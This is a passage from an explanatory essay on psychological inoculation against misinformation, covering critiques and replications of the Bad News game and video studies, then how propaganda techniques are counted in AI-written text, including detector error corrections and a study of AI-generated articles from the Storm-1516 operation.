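Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Before training, d′ is 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39. After training, it is 0.84 − (−0.55) = 1.39. Training has moved the cut-off without changing people's ability. The 2022 video experiments also measured improvement by this kind of difference between averages, so the same objection applies to them, although it doesn't show that their gains were spurious.

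Extra suspicion can do more harm than good, because most people see far more true news than false. If 900 of every 1,000 stories are true, the imaginary people in the table make 105 mistakes before training, rejecting 45 true stories and believing 60 false ones. After training they make 209, rejecting 180 true stories and believing 29 false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham add that disbelieving the truth can be the more dangerous mistake, as when it leads people to refuse an effective vaccine.

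### Replies and newer experiments

Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), including two of the researchers behind the videos, responded to the criticism in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. They added exercises in which players get feedback on their answers. In one experiment with 2,558 people, those who did the exercises became slightly better at telling true from false (d = 0.06), while those who only played the game did not. Both groups became more suspicious, but the increase was smaller with the exercises (0.16 against 0.35). Feedback plausibly helps because players also learn when they have wrongly rejected something true.

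In a broader defence of inoculation, researchers pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and analysed them using signal detection theory. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. This contradicts the earlier reanalysis of the games, and the disagreement is about what was measured as well as the statistics. Some studies tested whether people could tell true headlines from false ones, while others tested whether they could tell manipulative posts from neutral ones, and people can improve at the second task without improving at the first. The video experiments also tested people on posts written to use exactly the technique they had just watched, which made the test easier to pass.

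*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) followed up the most impressive result for *Bad News*, an improvement of 0.45 in an Indian study with 1,002 participants. Everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier. The 2025 study gave half of its 150 Indian participants the sets in the opposite order, and the improvement disappeared (d = 0.04). Its participants did not become significantly more suspicious either. The sample could have missed a small gain, and each test contained only two true headlines, so it measured only roughly whether people believe the truth. But the result is good evidence against an effect as large as 0.45.

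In their summary of earlier experiments on the game, no experiment that gave an effect size for better discrimination found one above 0.20, apart from the Indian study. Whichever side is right about the average, a single session of *Bad News* does not seem to improve people's judgement much.

It is less clear what people do when nobody is asking them to look for techniques. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested lessons about emotional language when participants had to notice it for themselves, and found limited effects. Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) report better results for vaccine misinformation in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, though willingness to share is only what people say they would do.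 Even when training works, the effect may not last. Bruns and colleagues cite several studies in which the protection weakened within one to two weeks.

Bruns and colleagues recommend that lessons concentrate on appeals to authority, the black-and-white fallacy and name calling. The black-and-white fallacy is a reasonable choice, but name calling is a strange one, because in their experiment it put readers off both false and true claims. Appeals to authority did help false claims, but pupils who learn to distrust every mention of experts will also distrust the accurate ones, and Bruns and colleagues warn about such general mistrust. Pupils would benefit more from learning to ask the Lees' questions about who the expert is, or Walton's about what the opinion rests on, than from learning to spot appeals to authority.

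### Counting techniques in AI-written text

Jose and colleagues asked three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3, to write propaganda articles on the themes of real news articles, then counted the techniques the models used. GPT-4o used about four times as many appeals to fear as human propagandists, Mistral used twice as many, and Llama used no more. GPT-4o also used about three times as much flag-waving as people did. All three models used more loaded language and exaggeration than people, while Llama and Mistral used less name calling.

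The prompt probably explains much of this, because it demanded an "extreme and uncompromising viewpoint", a passionate and urgent tone, and bold claims. The human authors had no such instructions, and many presumably wanted to pass as journalists. The counts show what these models produce when someone asks for crude propaganda, but they are weaker evidence that AI-written propaganda in general is more frightening than human propaganda.

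The counts also depend on software that makes mistakes. Jose and colleagues found that their detector mislabeled some factual reporting as an appeal to fear, including a sentence about people wondering when a major earthquake would strike the west coast. It flagged "praying for our state" as flag-waving, and it could count a reporter's quote of fans calling a goalkeeper "useless" as name calling. To limit such errors, the researchers counted a technique only when the software's confidence was at least 90%.

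The number of sentences that a detector flags is

flagged = (sentences with the technique × recall) + (sentences without it × false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of sentences without the technique that the detector flags anyway. Suppose a detector searches 1,000 sentences written by people and 1,000 written by a model, and finds 78% of the real appeals to fear, which is the recall Jose and colleagues measured on their test data. The other numbers below are invented.

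| | Real appeals to fear: people, model | False alarm rate: people, model | Flagged: people, model | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates | 20, 80 | 3%, 3% | 45, 90 | 2.0 |
| More false alarms on the model's text | 20, 20 | 1%, 6% | 25, 74 | 2.9 |

In the first row, the model uses four times as many appeals to fear as people do, but the detector counts only twice as many because false alarms add nearly the same number to both totals. Only about 16 of the 45 sentences flagged in the human text actually appeal to fear. In the second row, people and the model appeal to fear equally often, yet the model appears to do so almost three times as often. This could easily happen if a model writes dramatic sentences about everything and the detector mistakes drama for fear.

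A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the count:

real share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

For the model in the first row, this gives (0.09 − 0.03) / (0.78 − 0.03) = 0.08, the correct rate of 80 sentences in 1,000. The correction works only if someone has measured the error rates on the same kind of text. Jose and colleagues had experts check the detector on Llama's articles, where its agreement with them on appeals to fear was moderate (kappa 0.45 to 0.52, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 between the experts). They did not do this for GPT-4o's articles, which produced the most striking figure. The fourfold difference may be real, or even an underestimate, but the published checks aren't enough to tell.

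Icard and colleagues studied 2,646 French propaganda articles written with AI and published on 84 websites belonging to a pro-Russian operation known as Storm-1516. Most of the sites imitated news outlets. The study measured vague and subjective wording, negative tone and quotation, rather than the techniques on any of the lists, and compared the results with 2,385 articles from a French newspaper group. The propaganda was vaguer, more subjective and more negative, and on average 11% of its sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in the newspapers. These differences could come from the propagandists' aims, the use of AI or the choice of newspapers, and Icard and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate these causes.

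They also found traces of the software's prompts on 50 of the 84 sites, which gave them instructions behind the texts that annotators almost never have. One article ended with the model's checklist, confirming that it had removed references to other media, condemned President Macron and President Zelensky, and written positively about Putin. A reader of that article doesn't need to infer the intent to persuade from its wording, and could learn more about its purpose from the checklist than from any count of its techniques.
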